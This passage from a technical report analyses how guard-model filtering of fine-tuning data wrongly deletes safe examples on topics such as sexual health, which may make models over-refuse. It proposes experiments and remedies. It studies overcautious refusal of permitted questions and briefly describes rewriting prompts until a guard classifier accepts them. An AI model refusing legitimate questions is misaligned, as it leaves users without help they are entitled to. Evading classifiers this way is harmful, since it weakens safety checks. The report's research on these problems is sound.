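A model that has lost 40% of its sexual health examples might refuse more questions about sexual health or answer them less well. This is a reasonable inference, but the evidence for it is indirect. Stranisci and Hardmeier, and Mendu and colleagues, leave the effect on trained models to future work. The filtering experiments described earlier measured harmful responses and general task scores, not answers on the topics where the filter had removed many examples.

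A safety-only filter can raise the share of refusals in a dataset, and the rise may be much larger on a single topic than across the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 helpful responses on sexual health and 250 refusals. If the guard model wrongly flags 40% of the helpful responses and none of the refusals, 600 helpful responses and 250 refusals remain, and the share of refusals rises from 20% to 29%.

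Evidence from pretraining, such as O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments, makes it plausible that filtering leaves a model with less knowledge. Stranisci and colleagues also cite 2021 research by Xu and colleagues, in which filtering by identity terms made models work less well for the communities those terms refer to. But a fine-tuning filter doesn't remove what the model learned in pretraining, so over-refusal seems more likely than lost knowledge.

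Finished models are over-cautious on some of the same topics. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that handle images and text, and found the strongest over-sensitivity on suicide, self-harm and child sexual exploitation. Deliberate refusal training could explain this just as well as filtering.

To isolate the filter's effect, a developer could train three copies of the same model. The first would use the filtered data. The second would also use the safe responses that the guard model wrongly deleted. The third would use the filtered data plus the same number of safe responses on other topics, to control for the amount of data. All three would then answer the same harmless questions on the affected topic. If only the second model refused less and answered better than the first, restoring the deleted responses would be the likely reason.

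The test would need a separate measure of refusals because Llama Guard 3 classifies needless refusals as safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) detects refusals by matching common refusal phrases, and cites research in which such matching agreed closely with human judgements on XSTest.

### Ways to reduce the loss

**Counting removals by topic** takes the least work of the remedies and is a useful first step for the others. The developer labels every example by topic with a separate classifier, then compares the number of examples in each topic before and after filtering. Mendu and colleagues used an open classifier from NVIDIA to sort web pages into subjects such as health, law and news. A topic may have a high removal rate because it contains more harm, so someone has to read a sample of the deleted examples to see whether the guard model made mistakes. If 40% of the safe responses on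 a topic are wrongly deleted, 100 hand-labelled safe responses are enough to estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points.

**Separate thresholds** let a developer be more lenient on topics where the guard model is often wrong. Llama Guard gives only one score for its whole list of fourteen hazards, so the developer must either set the threshold by the topic of the example or run the guard model once per hazard. At the speed the SingGuard Team measured for its own guard model, running it once per hazard on 100,000 responses would take about 20 hours instead of an hour and a half.

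A higher threshold also recovers only wrongly flagged examples with moderate scores. On NotInject, Granite Guardian's average confidence in its false positives was between 61% and 71%, so a threshold of 0.8 would probably have avoided most of them. Llama Guard 3 made only one such error, but its confidence was 90%, so the same threshold wouldn't have prevented it.

Rewriting the hazard list is an alternative. Mendu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 detailed definitions and two examples per category. On a dataset from OpenAI, its precision rose from 56% to 64%, while the share of harmful text it caught fell from 81% to 78%. The paper's counts of harmful and harmless texts imply that the false positive rate fell from about 29% to 20%.

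**A middle label**, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", marks doubtful cases as neither safe nor unsafe. *RealGuard* reports results for Qwen3Guard in a strict mode, which presumably counts controversial text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which presumably counts it as safe. For the 8-billion-parameter version, switching from strict to loose raised F1 on XSTest responses from 92.1 to 93.7 but lowered it on SafeRLHF from 70.9 to 63.4. The label can also cover very different material. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, Qwen3Guard applied it to both the sentence about examining warts and an advertisement for cannabis sweets. A developer would do better to review these cases than to keep or drop them all.

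**Agreement between several guard models** works well for scattered errors but poorly for a topic that all of them misjudge. Suppose three guard models make independent errors and a response is flagged by majority vote. If each model wrongly flags 5% of ordinary safe responses, the majority flags only 0.7% of them. If each wrongly flags 40% of the safe responses on one topic, the majority still flags 35%. Requiring all three to agree before flagging a response reduces this to 6.4%, but if each model misses 10% of harmful responses, the combined filter misses 27%.

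Real errors aren't independent, so the benefit is smaller. All three guard models in the audit flagged mentions of women and transgender people more often, but they disagreed on many individual sentences. Llama Guard 3 differed most, and its agreement with the other two was only 0.30 to 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of that disagreement may come from its policy. Of the sentences it flagged and the older filters didn't, 69% fell under intellectual property or privacy.

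**A second review** has a larger model or a person check only the flagged examples. Arnett and colleagues use a small classifier, Celadon, to find historical texts that a larger model, Llama 3.1, should examine. Celadon labeled 100,000 texts in 5 minutes, while Llama 3.1 took 205. At Llama 3.1's speed, reviewing the 5,000 false positives from the opening example would take about ten minutes. A person spending a minute on each would need 83 hours, or less than seven hours for just the 400 on sexual health.

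The reviewer can also let harmful text back in. Suppose the guard model in the opening example also screened 2,000 unsafe responses and caught 1,800 of them. A reviewer who restores 80% of the safe responses it removed and 10% of the unsafe ones would bring back 4,000 safe responses but also 180 unsafe ones, nearly doubling the number of unsafe responses left in the data from 200 to 380. Since small numbers of harmful examples can do a lot of damage, the developer may want a stricter reviewer for the most dangerous hazards.

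Rewriting keeps some of the material that a filter would delete. Arnett and colleagues designed their pipeline for texts mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries, which are too scarce to discard freely. The Celadon classifier rates each text from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of discrimination. A text with a total below 4 normally stays unchanged, so it can include some descriptions of violence. Llama 3.1 adds a content warning to moderately toxic texts and rewrites the worst ones. It doesn't receive Celadon's ratings, so it can still classify a text as harmless. The team reports the classifier's accuracy and speed but no test of a model trained on the resulting data. They checked their labelling method against only 15 passages that people had labelled.

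Rewriting text to pass a filter can easily destroy its meaning. Lek and colleagues use LLaDA-Guard to replace the words that contribute most to an unsafe score until Qwen3Guard accepts the prompt. This succeeded for 99% of the XSTest prompts but only 17% of those in OpenAI's moderation dataset. In one example, a request for the best ways "to cause the end of the world" became a request for the best ways "to understand the concept of the universe", which is safe but about a different subject. A sexual health answer rewritten this way could lose the information that made it worth keeping and still pass the filter and count as a rescued example.
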